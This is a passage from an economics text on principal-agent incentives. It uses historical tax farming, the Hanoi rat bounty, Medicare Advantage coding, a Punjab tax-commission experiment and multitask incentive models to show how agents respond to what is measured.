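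The stated hope for the life lease was that contractors would take better care of the peasants and try to raise production over the long term. This is the same argument as in the worked example. Pamuk thinks the life lease in fact let the state borrow for longer, with future taxes as collateral.

When the state sells a lease, a longer term both protects the base and raises more cash immediately. In the example, a farmer with enough credit would pay 100 in advance for a two-year lease, compared with 60 for one year. These two aims conflict later, because a state that needs money badly enough to sell its future revenue will soon need money again. In 1714 the sultan took back the life leases in most provinces, and in 1717 he restored them at prices nearly 50 percent above the original bids. A holder who feared another recall had reason to collect more now, as if the lease were short.

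Holders of life leases also divided them and sublet the parts. The person who dealt with the peasants might have a much shorter contract than the leaseholder in Istanbul, who had the right to the district's taxes for life. Balla and Johnson report that the subcontractors' terms lengthened too, so some of the benefit may have reached the villages. But neither they nor Pamuk compare how heavily life leaseholders and earlier tax farmers taxed the peasants.

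The state often could not recover a farm when the holder died, because the heirs kept it, and some holders stopped sending money to Istanbul altogether. Pamuk writes that state revenue fell as a result. Karaman and Pamuk (2010), in *Ottoman state finances in European perspective*, find that central revenue was only slightly higher in the 1780s than in the 1560s. This comparison begins more than a century before the first life leases and includes several wars, so it cannot show how much of the stagnation the leases caused.

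Life leases therefore had a cost that does not appear in the example. When a district grew, a ruler who auctioned its farm every year could collect the gains, but one who had sold it for life gave them up until the holder died, or longer if the family refused to return the farm.

### Financiers in England and France

England and France first auctioned their tax farms competitively, then later gave them to small groups of financiers, a system Johnson and Koyama call cabal tax farming. Negotiation brings in less revenue than a good auction, so they explain the change by the kings' need to borrow.

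A tax farmer could lend to the king and recover the money by deducting it from later rent. But nobody could force the king to repay. He could cancel the lease, keep the loan and sell the farm to another bidder. The more bidders there were, the closer the new price would be to the old one and the less the king would lose by defaulting, so farmers who understood this would lend little.

If a single group held the farms, no rival could easily replace it. In the model, a king who defaults on the group has to collect the tax directly ever after. He repays a loan of size x as long as

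δ ≥ (x − g) / (x + g)

where δ is the weight that he gives to revenue from the next contract compared with this one. The term g is a quarter of the difference between what the tax is worth to the group and what it is worth to the king under direct collection. In the earlier example these values were 75 and 50, so g is 6.25. If δ is 0.8, the group can safely lend up to about 56.

A king who depends on such a group has more reason to make taxes easier to collect, because he can no longer use an auction to find the cheapest collector. Standard weights, measures and rules make collection cheaper for everybody, but they help the king most, since he was the worst at it. Suppose they raise the two values to 80 and 70. Then g falls to 2.5 and the largest safe loan falls to 22.5. The king is also more tempted to default, because direct collection is now a better alternative. Johnson and Koyama use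 this to explain why the system lasted longer in France, where local taxes and laws varied more than in England.

The dates fit this account fairly well.

| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive auctions | Customs from 1568 | Until the seventeenth century, with growing consolidation |
| Consolidation | Great Farm of the customs, 1604 | Salt, customs and sales taxes each consolidated, 1578–1604 |
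| One dominant group | By 1640 | Company of General Farms, 1681 |
| Direct collection | Customs 1671, excise 1683 | After the Revolution of 1789 |

Lending grew at the same time. Between 1614 and 1656, French tax farmers' recorded loans to the crown ranged from about half of the lease price to 130 percent of it. In England, James I usually borrowed against one year's rent, while Charles I borrowed against several years' rent. The English crown accepted less than the highest possible rent as part of what it paid for the loans. A fixed rent below the market price can also prevent the ratchet effect, though that was not the crown's reason for it.

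French kings often broke their contracts before the farms were combined under one group. Balla and Johnson count broken leases in 26 of the 68 largest farms between 1598 and 1655. Johnson and Koyama, citing the same historian, say that only a third of leases ran their full term. These figures are hard to reconcile, but both suggest that leases were insecure. After the finance minister Jean-Baptiste Colbert began to combine the farms in 1661, total lease prices rose sharply. The company that grew out of this consolidation lost its farms only once between 1681 and 1789, during the financier John Law's failed reforms of 1716–1720.

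Balla and Johnson attribute the higher prices to more secure leases. If they are right, bidders valued security, as expected from the example. But the higher prices do not show that farmers treated taxpayers better, because a farmer with a secure lease might either protect the tax base or invest in catching more evaders, and both would make the lease worth more.

Johnson and Koyama tested the prediction about standardization by counting the French crown's orders restricting or standardizing local nobles' rights over tolls, courts, labour services and measures. The number of orders jumped after 1559 and again after 1661, when the crown was consolidating its tax farms. The timing supports the prediction, but Colbert was pursuing both consolidation and standardization in the second period, and he may have wanted a more uniform kingdom for other reasons.

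The evidence on why English tax farming ended also supports more than one explanation. Historians have blamed the king's extravagance, the cost of war with the Dutch, and a quarrel between the Lord Treasurer and the head of the new customs syndicate. Johnson and Koyama argue that a break was inevitable because direct collection had become nearly as good as farming. Their model cannot settle the matter because it has only one divergence between two countries to explain, and they accept that chance played some part. The excise farmers were still advancing the king £250,000 in 1677, six years after the customs had moved to direct collection.

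### Why rulers farmed their revenue

Historians and economists explain revenue farming in three main ways: rulers could not monitor officials, needed credit, or wanted the farmer to bear the risk of a bad year.

Risk is probably the weakest of these. Coşgel and Miceli point out that a government with many taxes in many regions can spread its risks better than one collector can. A government that farms its taxes also takes on the risk that the farmer will go bankrupt. Johnson and Koyama note that English and French kings reduced the rent after wars and other shocks, so they rarely received a fixed sum. Kings' attitudes to risk also did not change suddenly in 1604, 1671 or 1683. Farmers may still have been paid to carry some of the risk. According to White (2004), *From privatized to government‐administered tax collection*, the farmers of eighteenth-century France earned high returns while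 absorbing fluctuations in revenue.

Coşgel and Miceli also doubt that governments farmed taxes to get credit. The farmers had to borrow the advance payment themselves, quite possibly from the same lenders that the government could have used. Some governments farmed taxes even though they could borrow cheaply elsewhere. Johnson and Koyama's model at least partly answers the first objection. A farmer could recover a loan to the king from the taxes he already held, whereas an ordinary lender had to wait for the king to pay. Lenders who did not trust the French king were willing to lend to the Company of General Farms.

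The second objection is stronger, because the Dutch Republic and Spain had other sources of credit and still farmed taxes. But they kept competitive auctions, as Johnson and Koyama's model predicts, so the need for credit explains why a ruler would give the farms to one group better than it explains why a ruler would farm taxes at all.

Monitoring costs explain more of the general pattern. Priks treats the choice between farmers and officials as a tradeoff between the profit farmers keep and the cost of stopping officials from stealing. In England, officials became easier to watch as towns grew, roads improved and businesses kept better records. In 1700, about 13 percent of people in England and Wales lived in towns of at least 10,000, compared with 9 percent in France, where the journey from Paris to Toulouse took two weeks in the seventeenth century. White likewise attributes France's late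 change to the difficulty of monitoring employees, as well as the cost of borrowing.

Priks also points to England's better credit after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament gained control over public finance. But England had already stopped farming out the customs and the excise by then, so better credit can explain why it never went back to farming but not why it stopped.

Coşgel and Miceli add a fourth explanation, the advantage of a fixed rent when the tax base varies. They argue that farming spread in the late sixteenth and seventeenth centuries because inflation, population growth and political turmoil made revenue harder to predict. The timing fits, but war finance was growing in the same period, so we cannot tell from the timing alone whether farming spread for this reason or because of the need for credit.

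None of these explanations requires rulers to have made a mistake. Elizabeth I, who introduced the competitive customs farms, got more revenue from them than from direct collection. A king at war may also have accepted a smaller tax base in ten years in exchange for a loan that month. In that case, the farmer who depleted the tax base was doing what the king wanted, and the loss fell on taxpayers and later kings.

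Özbek makes the strongest case that tax farming could serve a modern state. In its reform edict of 1839, the Ottoman government complained that a tax farmer of bad character would care only about profit and behave oppressively, yet it kept farming out its main agricultural tax until the end of the empire. It shrank the farms from whole provinces to districts and then to single villages, and it supervised the auctions better. Between 1841 and 1911 state revenue tripled after inflation, while the economy took nearly a century to double. The government had only about 1,500 tax collectors of its own for more than 100,000 towns and villages, so they could not have produced much of this increase.

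Smaller tax farms and closer supervision may have mattered more than the lease, and there is no comparable region without tax farming to test this against. Higher revenue also does not show that taxpayers were better off. But removing the tax farmers did not necessarily help taxpayers. In 1840 the government replaced many of the large tax farmers with appointed directors, who collected on the state's behalf. The directors abused their positions, the moneylenders stopped paying in advance, and peasants whose burden had increased revolted across the Balkan and Anatolian provinces. Within about two years the government went back to leasing out tax collection.

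## Bounties, fees and commissions

A bounty, fee or commission pays the agent for each unit that the principal counts, such as a dead rat, a diagnosis or a rupee of tax. In the first worked example, the agent could raise the count only through more effort. In practice, an agent can sometimes create units to be counted, relabel existing things so that they count, or take money to leave a unit uncounted.

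### Rat tails in Hanoi

In 1902 the French administration in Hanoi was trying to rid the city of rats, which scientists had recently linked to the spread of plague. The historian Michael Vann reconstructed the episode from French colonial records in *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* (2003). The administration first hired Vietnamese workers to hunt rats in the sewers, and on one day in June they killed more than 20,000. But the rats kept coming and the workers went on strike, so the administration offered the public one cent per rat. People claimed the money by handing in a tail, so officials didn't have to handle thousands of carcasses.

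Officials then began to notice live rats without tails. Catchers were cutting off the tails and releasing the animals so they could breed. Vann also found reports of people on the edge of the city raising rats for the bounty. The administration ended the scheme.

A tail proves that somebody caught a rat, but the rat may still be alive. The catcher earns a cent either way, and a live rat will breed more rats with tails to collect. The longer a catcher expects the bounty to last, the more reason he has to let rats go. Revenue farmers who expected to keep collecting for a long time had a reason to leave peasants their oxen, which suited the ruler, but the same expectation led rat catchers to protect the animals their principal wanted to destroy.

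Requiring the whole rat would have stopped people from releasing rats, but not from breeding them. Suppose that wild rats get harder to catch as they become scarcer, so that the effort of catching the next one costs 0.1 cents more for every thousand already caught, and that anyone can rear a rat for 0.6 cents. At a bounty of 0.5 cents, people catch 5,000 wild rats and rear none. At one cent, they catch 6,000, since rearing is cheaper after that, and rear as many as they have room for. If they rear 10,000, the city pays $160 instead of $25 and gets rid of only 1,000 more wild rats. Once the bounty exceeds the cost of rearing a rat, raising it further brings in more reared rats but no more wild ones.

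In a similar but better-known story, British officials in Delhi offer a bounty for dead cobras, and people start to breed them. When the officials find out and cancel the bounty, the breeders release their snakes, and the city ends up with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after this story in 2001. British India did pay rewards for dead snakes, but no known record from the time shows the breeding or the release in Delhi. Vann argues that nobody can prove the cobra story, whereas the Hanoi case is documented. The Hanoi evidence shows that people cheated, but it doesn't show what share of the tails came from cheating.

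### Diagnoses in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some disabled people. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In 2025, 55 percent of eligible people had instead chosen Medicare Advantage. In that program, the government pays a private insurer a fixed sum per member, averaging about $16,200 for 2026.

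If the payment were the same for everyone, insurers would profit most from enrolling healthy people. Medicare therefore multiplies the payment by a risk score, which depends on the member's age and sex and rises with each serious condition on record. This makes sick members less unprofitable, but it also gives insurers, who submit the diagnoses, a reason to record more of them.

The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC) advises Congress on these payments. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) gives the example, at 2022 rates, of an 80-year-old man with diabetes. The insurer gets $6,726 for his age and sex, $1,284 for the diabetes, and another $3,620 if it also records vascular disease. In effect, each diagnosis has its own piece rate, which averages about $3,400 a year for the 20 most common conditions.

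The extra diagnosis can be accurate. Medicare sets the payment for each condition using records from traditional Medicare, where doctors are mostly paid by the procedure and have little reason to record every condition. An insurer therefore gets paid more for the same patient if it records more conditions than those doctors would.

Diabetes is an example of relabelling. Medicare Advantage insurers recorded diabetes without complications less often than traditional Medicare did, and diabetes with complications far more often. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, responded by giving all grades of diabetes the same value.

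Insurers have two main ways to find more diagnoses. In a health risk assessment, a clinician asks members about their health, often at home. In a chart review, staff search medical records for conditions that doctors did not report. In 2022, a third of the conditions from assessments and 27 percent of those from chart reviews appeared in no other record of treatment that year. MedPAC estimates that diagnoses supported only by assessments or chart reviews brought insurers about $34 billion in 2023.

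Extra diagnoses also help an insurer compete. An insurer that offers to cover its members for less than a benchmark gets part of the difference as a rebate, which it can spend on benefits such as dental care. A higher risk score raises the benchmark. MedPAC compares three hypothetical plans with the same members, each of whom costs $900 a month in every plan.

| Plan | Quality rating | Risk score | Adjusted benchmark | Monthly rebate |
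|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 stars | 0.97 | $923 | $15 |
| B | 3.5 stars | 1.03 | $981 | $52 |
| Z | 5 stars | 0.97 | $970 | $49 |

Plan B gains slightly more by recording extra diagnoses than Plan Z does by earning the top quality rating.

MedPAC projects that in 2026 Medicare will pay insurers $76 billion (14 percent) more than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare.

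| Component | Effect on payments | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from traditional Medicare at the same risk scores and in the same counties | −1% | −$3 billion |
| Members who would cost less than their scores predict even in traditional Medicare | +11% | $57 billion |
| More diagnoses recorded | +4% | $22 billion |

Most of the overpayment therefore comes from who joins these plans, and only the last row measures relabelling. (KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* gives $28 billion for coding in 2026, which is MedPAC's figure for 2025.)

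To estimate the coding effect, MedPAC compares average risk scores in the two programmes. It adjusts for age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (the programme for people with low incomes) and whether people live in an institution, and attributes all the remaining difference to coding. Scores in Medicare Advantage are about 10 percent higher. The law requires CMS to cut them by at least 5.9 percent, which leaves them about 4 percent too high (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.04).

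The cut is the same for every insurer, although their coding varies widely. In 2024, scores at the ten largest insurers ranged from about 8 percent below the level in traditional Medicare to about 20 percent above it. The cut therefore penalizes insurers that add few diagnoses and leaves the others with much of their gain.

Insurers dispute these estimates. In *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the coding difference at 1.5 to 2 percent, compared with 10 percent in MedPAC's earlier work. The 10 percent appears to be MedPAC's 2025 figure after the cut required by law. MedPAC's equivalent figure is now 4 percent, so if the two analyses measure the same thing, the disagreement is much smaller than the memo suggests.

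MedPAC's estimate fell mainly because CMS finished phasing in a new formula, which removed or levelled out many of the diagnoses that insurers recorded unusually often. With 2024 data, the coding difference is about 18 percent under the old formula and 9 percent under the new one.

The memo also objects that a change in MedPAC's method nearly quadrupled its estimate of overpayments for 2024, with no change in the programme. That is a good reason to be cautious about the exact total, though it doesn't show that the older method was better. *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025), from AHIP, another industry group, makes the weaker argument that CMS rebutted MedPAC by keeping the cut at the legal minimum. CMS has never gone beyond that minimum, even when MedPAC's estimates were much higher, so its decision is little evidence of how much extra coding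 there is.

MedPAC's method attributes higher scores to coding rather than to worse health, a weakness that MedPAC (2026) acknowledges in a conference presentation. If people in Medicare Advantage are sicker than others of the same age, sex and circumstances, the estimate is too high. MedPAC cites a study of laboratory data that found no more obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol or kidney disease among Medicare Advantage enrollees, but more diabetes. Several recent studies that used other methods produced slightly larger estimates than MedPAC's.

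The most direct evidence comes from doctors who joined corporate practices, many of which share in insurers' revenue. Their Medicare Advantage patients' risk scores rose by 25 percent within two years, but the patients did not use more care, and scores based on their prescriptions did not rise. Relabelling is therefore well established, and the dispute is mostly about how much of it occurs. That dispute was continuing in September 2026, when MedPAC's chair defended the overpayment estimates at a Better Medicare Alliance forum (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*).

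Some diagnoses are unsupported. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that auditors found almost $180 million in overpayments to two plans over two years. In January 2026 the health system Kaiser Permanente settled similar allegations for $556 million without admitting wrongdoing. The government alleged that Kaiser had added about half a million diagnoses over a decade, according to *Medicare Advantage insurers face new curbs on overcharges in Trump plan* (KIOS, 2026).

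CMS proposed changes in November to strengthen its audits, and it estimates that they could recover about $9 billion for each year of payments, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). But audits only check whether the medical record supports the diagnosis. A true diagnosis that a doctor in traditional Medicare would not have bothered to record passes the audit and still raises the payment.

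### Property tax and bribes in Punjab

In the Pakistani province of Punjab, urban property tax depends on a building's size, location and use. The tax on a rented home is ten times that on an owner-occupied one, and the tax on commercial premises is three to six times that on homes. A team of an inspector, a clerk and a constable decides how much property is taxable and which rate applies, keeps the records on paper and faces few audits. Official valuations were on average about 19 percent lower than those of independent surveyors.

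Khan, Khwaja and Olken, in *Tax Farming Redux*, tested paying such officials a commission. From July 2011 they used public lotteries to assign the province's 482 tax units, called circles, to one of three pay schemes or a control group. The experiment lasted two years, and by the second year the three schemes covered 218 circles in total. All staff kept their base salaries.

- The revenue scheme paid each team 20 to 40 percent of what it collected above a benchmark based on earlier years.
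- Revenue plus used the same formula, then added or subtracted about three quarters of base salary for the best and worst thirds of circles, ranked by taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of assessments.
- The flexible bonus was a fixed supplement that a committee of senior officials raised or lowered after judging performance on a longer list of criteria.

The payments were large enough for many staff to double their salaries. The benchmarks used collections from two to four years earlier, and most inspectors move to a new circle every two or three years. High collections therefore rarely raised an inspector's own later target, which limited the ratchet effect.

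After two years, revenue in the circles with performance pay was 9.4 log points, or about 10 percent, higher than in the control group. It had grown by about 41 percent, compared with 28 percent in the control circles. Khan and colleagues used bank records to confirm that the money had been received.

| Scheme | Gain in total revenue (log points) | Gain in current-year taxes (log points) | Return on incentive payments |
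|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 12.9 | 15.2 | 35% to 51% |
| Revenue plus | 9.3 | 8.1 | 14% to 28% |
| Flexible bonus | 5.6 | 3.5 | −14% to 0% |

The revenue scheme raised the most money, and adding criteria reduced the gain. The gap between the revenue scheme and the average of the other two is statistically significant for current-year taxes, but it could be due to chance for total revenue, which includes erratic collections of old debts.

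The extra criteria also did little for taxpayer satisfaction or the accuracy of assessments, which they were meant to protect. Taxpayers were slightly more satisfied under revenue plus than in the control group, but the difference was within the margin of error, and assessments became, if anything, less accurate. Under the flexible bonus, taxpayers were less satisfied than in the control group. Across all three schemes, neither satisfaction nor accuracy changed noticeably.

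The extra tax came from a small number of owners. In circles with performance pay, teams added or revalued about 180 properties over the two years, compared with 97 in control circles. Most of the additional properties were new to the tax rolls, but more than half of these dated from before 2011, so the inspectors had probably already known about them. Reassessed properties tended to be valuable, and their new valuations were about right on average.

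Most other owners paid no more tax, but bribes went up. Surveyors asked owners what someone with a similar property would typically pay in bribes each year. Owners in circles with performance pay gave answers 594 rupees (about 32 percent) higher than those in the control group, and also said that bribes were more frequent. The estimate of the amount is imprecise and relies on what owners said about others. The statistical evidence for the increase in frequency is stronger.

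Khan and colleagues explain both results with a model of collusion. The inspector knows the true tax and can hide it in return for a bribe. For each rupee hidden, the taxpayer bears a cost α, such as the risk that officials will seal the property, and the inspector bears a cost β, such as guilt or the risk of punishment. The inspector also gives up a commission of r. The two will collude as long as

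r + α + β < 1

because the rupee saved is then worth more than everything they lose by hiding it. If γ is the taxpayer's bargaining power, between 0 and 1, then

bribe = [γ(r + β) + (1 − γ)(1 − α)] × tax due

Suppose two owners each owe 100 and have the same bargaining power as the inspector. The table shows what happens when the inspector's team starts earning a 30 percent commission.

| | Costs of collusion | Without commission | With 30% commission |
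|---|---|---|---|
| Owner A | α = 0.2, β = 0.3 | Bribe of 55, no tax | Bribe of 70, no tax |
| Owner B | α = 0.4, β = 0.4 | Bribe of 50, no tax | No bribe, tax of 100 |

An honest assessment of owner A would now earn the team 30, so the team wants more for hiding the property. Owner A and the team split this cost, so the bribe rises by 15, and the government still gets nothing from owner A. The commission makes collusion too expensive for owner B, so the government collects 100 and pays out 30. The commission therefore increases revenue only from owners like B, whose costs of collusion are already high, while owners who still collude pay higher bribes.

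Harder work would not explain the higher bribes, though it would also have raised revenue. Inspectors did not report longer hours, and they spent more time in the office and less in the field. In 70 circles, staff got the same reports and meetings as staff in the revenue scheme, but no money. Judging by those circles, the feeling of being watched could account for at most about a third of the effect.

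The model leaves out extortion, in which an inspector threatens to charge more than the owner owes. Khan and colleagues justify this by pointing out that most properties were undertaxed. Inspectors also told them that influential taxpayers could get an inspector transferred. A commission could do more harm where officials are powerful enough to overcharge people.

The revenue scheme paid for itself, bringing in 135 to 151 rupees for every 100 paid to staff, but it made corruption worse for most owners. Khan and colleagues suggest combining commissions with audits that penalize collusion, or using them briefly, for example during a general revaluation. Properties that inspectors add to the rolls should keep producing revenue after the commissions end.

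### Why American officials moved to salaries

American governments once paid many of their officials by results. Some states used "tax ferrets", who searched for property that owners had hidden from the assessor and kept a percentage of the tax they uncovered. In *Against the Profit Motive* (2013), the legal historian Nicholas Parrillo describes many similar arrangements. Prosecutors earned a fee for each conviction, customs officers took a share of fines and seized goods, and court clerks charged a fee for each immigrant who became a citizen. Congress abolished the customs officers' shares in 1874 and put federal prosecutors on salaries in 1896. By 1940 salaries had replaced most of these payments.

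Parrillo's explanation depends on whether the person dealing with the official wanted the service the official provided. An immigrant seeking citizenship and the clerk who collected the fee both gained from an approval, so neither had much reason to insist on the rules. Such fees made officials attentive to the people they served, but became a problem when lawmakers wanted officials to refuse more requests.

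Bounties had the opposite effect, because they paid officials to catch people who did not want to be caught. Legislatures had used bounties to enforce taxes and regulations that many people resisted. But a government can check only a small part of what people own and do, so it relies on most of them to comply when nobody is looking. Taxpayers who believed an official was pursuing them for profit, even on technicalities, had less reason to cooperate. In Parrillo's account, lawmakers chose salaries to make enforcement look fair and win back cooperation, even though salaried officials would pursue offenders less eagerly.

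Parrillo's explanation differs from Coşgel and Miceli's view that states adopted salaries as they became better at monitoring their officials. Better monitoring could make it possible for a state to give up incentives, and Parrillo explains why it might want to do so even if they brought in money. His evidence is stronger on what lawmakers believed than on whether compliance improved after the switch to salaries. In Punjab, two years of commissions did not make taxpayers noticeably less satisfied, but that may be too short a time for trust to decline, and many of those taxpayers could still pay a bribe to keep their tax low.

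Salaries have drawbacks too. Punjab's inspectors had worked for salaries alone before the experiment, and even at the end of it, when surveyors sampled properties, they could not find 16 percent of them on the tax rolls.

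## Paying for one part of a job

Most jobs have several parts, and the principal can often measure only some of them. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr collected examples in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Universities hoped professors would teach well, but promoted them for research. Orphanages existed to find homes for children, but a director who kept more children got a larger budget and more staff. Kerr argued that organisations often complained about behaviour they were rewarding.

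The Hanoi rat catchers faked what officials counted. An agent with several tasks can also do harm by working honestly on the part of the job that pays and neglecting the rest.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, dispute that this is folly. They argue that organisations, including some that Kerr criticised, often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that it can then make sense to reward one and hope for the other. Whether it does depends on how much of B people will do without a reward and how strongly the principal rewards A. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to calculate this, which Kerr had not.

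### Two tasks and one measure

Their main example is the argument in the United States over paying teachers for test scores. A teacher can put effort e₁ into the basic skills that the test covers, and effort e₂ into things it leaves out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. The model has four parts:

- B(e₁, e₂) is the benefit to the principal from both kinds of teaching.
- C(e₁, e₂) is the agent's personal cost of doing them.
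- x = e₁ + luck is the signal, here the test score. Luck averages zero and has variance σ².
- Pay is a + bx, the linear rule again.

The full model allows any number of tasks and signals, with a piece rate for each signal. If r is the agent's risk aversion, the joint surplus is

B(e₁, e₂) − C(e₁, e₂) − ½rb²σ²

In the first worked example, an agent without incentive pay did no work. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume instead that people are happy to do a certain amount without it. This assumption matters much more with two tasks than with one, because the principal cannot pay for e₂ and depends on the teacher's willingness to do some of it anyway.

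The teacher adds effort on the tested skills until a little more costs b, and adds effort on the untested ones until a little more would start to feel like a burden:

C₁ = b and C₂ = 0

A single subscript means the effect of a little more effort on that task, so C₁ is the marginal cost of teaching the tested skills. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each marginal cost rises as the agent puts more effort into that task. C₁₂ measures how much the marginal cost of one task rises with effort on the other. It is positive if the tasks compete for the agent's time and energy, and negative if doing one makes the other easier.

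Suppose the tasks compete and the principal raises b. The teacher spends more effort on the tested skills, which makes the other teaching more tiring, so the teacher does less of it. Each extra unit of e₁ displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of e₂. At the best piece rate, the gain from one more unit of e₁, after subtracting its cost to the teacher and the value of the displaced teaching, just equals the cost of the extra risk. This gives

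b = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

The numerator is the value of one more unit of tested teaching, less the value of the untested teaching it displaces. The denominator is the usual correction for risk. The term in its round brackets is the increase in b needed to get one more unit of e₁. If the teacher does not mind risk, or the score contains no luck, the denominator is 1.

The table gives the best piece rate in that case, with B₁ and C₂₂ both equal to 1.

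| Value of a unit of untested teaching (B₂) | Tasks compete (C₁₂ = 0.5) | Tasks are independent (C₁₂ = 0) | Tasks help each other (C₁₂ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

When the tasks compete and a unit of other teaching is worth B₂ = 2, each extra unit of tested teaching adds 1 but displaces half a unit of other teaching, also worth 1. The principal therefore gains nothing by rewarding test scores, even though the scores are valuable. When the tasks help each other, the principal should reward scores more strongly than their own value justifies, because the reward also increases untested teaching.

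A negative rate would fine teachers for good scores to make the other teaching more attractive. Teachers could respond by getting pupils to do badly on purpose. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if the agent can lower the measured result without effort, the best rate can be exactly zero, even for a useful task that the principal can measure perfectly.

When a job has several tasks, the right incentive for one depends on how well the principal can measure both that task and the others that compete with it. A very accurate test of basic skills does not justify a large bonus if nobody can measure the rest of what a teacher does. In the classic theory, by contrast, a better measure of the task always justifies a stronger incentive.

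### When a flat wage is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 describes an extreme case of this. A homeowner hires a contractor to remodel a kitchen and can easily check when the work is finished, but cannot measure how much care the contractor takes. A job done without any care is worthless, however quickly it is finished. An hour spent on speed tires the contractor exactly as much as an hour spent on care. The contractor is content to work some number of hours, say 30 a week, without a bonus.

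Under a flat wage, the contractor works 30 hours and does not mind how they are split between speed and care, so the homeowner can ask for the most valuable mix. That mix includes some care, and the job has some value.

If the contractor also gets a bonus for finishing early, an hour spent on speed earns money, while an equally tiring hour spent on care earns nothing. The contractor therefore stops taking care, however small the bonus is. The finished work is worthless, and the contractor spends more than 30 hours on it.

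A penalty for finishing early does no better than a flat wage. The contractor spends no time on speed, and any work they do goes into care. The homeowner could have asked for 30 hours of care under a flat wage, and would have done so if that were the best mix. A flat wage is therefore best, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

The result is extreme because the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes for the contractor. If a long day of careful work leaves some energy for arranging deliveries, a small bonus shifts only some of the contractor's hours, and the earlier formula applies.

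Holmstrom and Milgrom use the proposition to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion, although delays are common and very disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do reward it, and commercial buyers can specify and check quality better. They also mention another explanation that fits this pattern, which is that homeowners keep changing the design, and each change would cancel the deadline.

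### Employees and owners

The same reasoning may explain why employees usually have weaker incentives than independent contractors. Suppose a worker divides effort between making sales this month and maintaining an asset whose value nobody can measure, such as customers' goodwill. If the two tasks are perfect substitutes for the worker, any commission on sales will lead an employee to neglect the asset entirely, so the firm should pay a fixed wage.

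A contractor who owns the asset has the opposite bias. The contractor keeps any increase in its value, and would spend all day looking after it if sales paid nothing. The contract therefore needs a strong incentive to sell. Ownership is the better arrangement when the agent can tolerate risk and the asset's value does not swing too much.

Fast-food chains fit the model well. Around 1990, franchisees paid at most 10 percent of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive, although the restaurants were otherwise very similar. In the electronics industry, Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found that firms were most likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent representatives, where individual sales were hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom already knew these facts when they published the model,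 so the facts support it less strongly than a successful prediction would.

### A measure that misdirects effort

George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) shows that this problem can arise even with a single task and an agent who doesn't mind risk. A measure that responds to effort at the wrong times is enough to cause it.

In Baker's model, the agent signs the contract and then learns something about the conditions before deciding how hard to work. One unit of effort adds V to what the principal values and P to the proxy. Both depend on the conditions, which the principal cannot see. For simplicity, suppose that V and P each average 1 and that effort e costs the agent e²/2.

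An agent with piece rate b chooses effort bP. The agent therefore works hardest when effort does most for the proxy, which may not be when it does most for the principal. On average, this effort is worth b times the average of V × P, and costs b²/2 times the average of P². The surplus is highest when b equals the first average divided by the second:

b* = (ρσ_Vσ_P + 1)/(σ_P² + 1)

Here b* is the best piece rate, σ_V and σ_P are the standard deviations of V and P across conditions, and ρ is the correlation between V and P. The 1s come from their averages.

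Suppose the owner of a garage pays a mechanic a share of each repair bill. A unit of effort adds 1.5 to the value of the repair on half of the cars and 0.5 on the other half. It also raises the bill by 1.5 on half of the cars and by 0.5 on the rest, but the cars where it adds more to the bill aren't necessarily the ones where it adds more value. If the mechanic matches effort to value, the surplus is 0.625, the highest possible.

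| Where effort raises the bill most | ρ | Best rate | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the cars where it is most valuable | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| On cars unrelated to its value | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| On the cars where it is least valuable | −1 | 0.6 | 0.225 |

In the last row, the mechanic does three times as much work on the cars that need it less. Lowering the rate to 0.6 reduces the wasted effort but doesn't correct the imbalance. At a rate of 1, the surplus would be only 0.125.

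The formula uses the correlation between effort's effect on the bill and its effect on value, not the correlation between the bill and value. Bills and value might rise and fall together because some cars are in worse shape, and the bill could still be a poor guide to where the mechanic should work. Luck that changes the bill without changing what effort adds to it does no harm here, because the mechanic does not mind risk.

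Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that Baker's model is mathematically a special case of theirs. An agent who works differently on different kinds of car is in effect dividing effort among several tasks when the principal sees only the total.

### The angle between the proxy and the objective

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two numbers, one for its distortion and one for its risk. Distortion has a simple geometric form. List how much a unit of effort on each task adds to the objective, and do the same for the proxy. Each list is an arrow, or vector, with one dimension per task. If β is the angle between the two arrows, then for a risk-neutral agent

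highest attainable surplus = first-best surplus × cos²β

The first-best surplus is what the two parties could have if the principal could pay for the objective itself. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) derives this version from the cosine that Baker proposed. At an angle of zero, no surplus is lost. At 45 degrees, half is lost, and at 90 degrees the proxy is useless.

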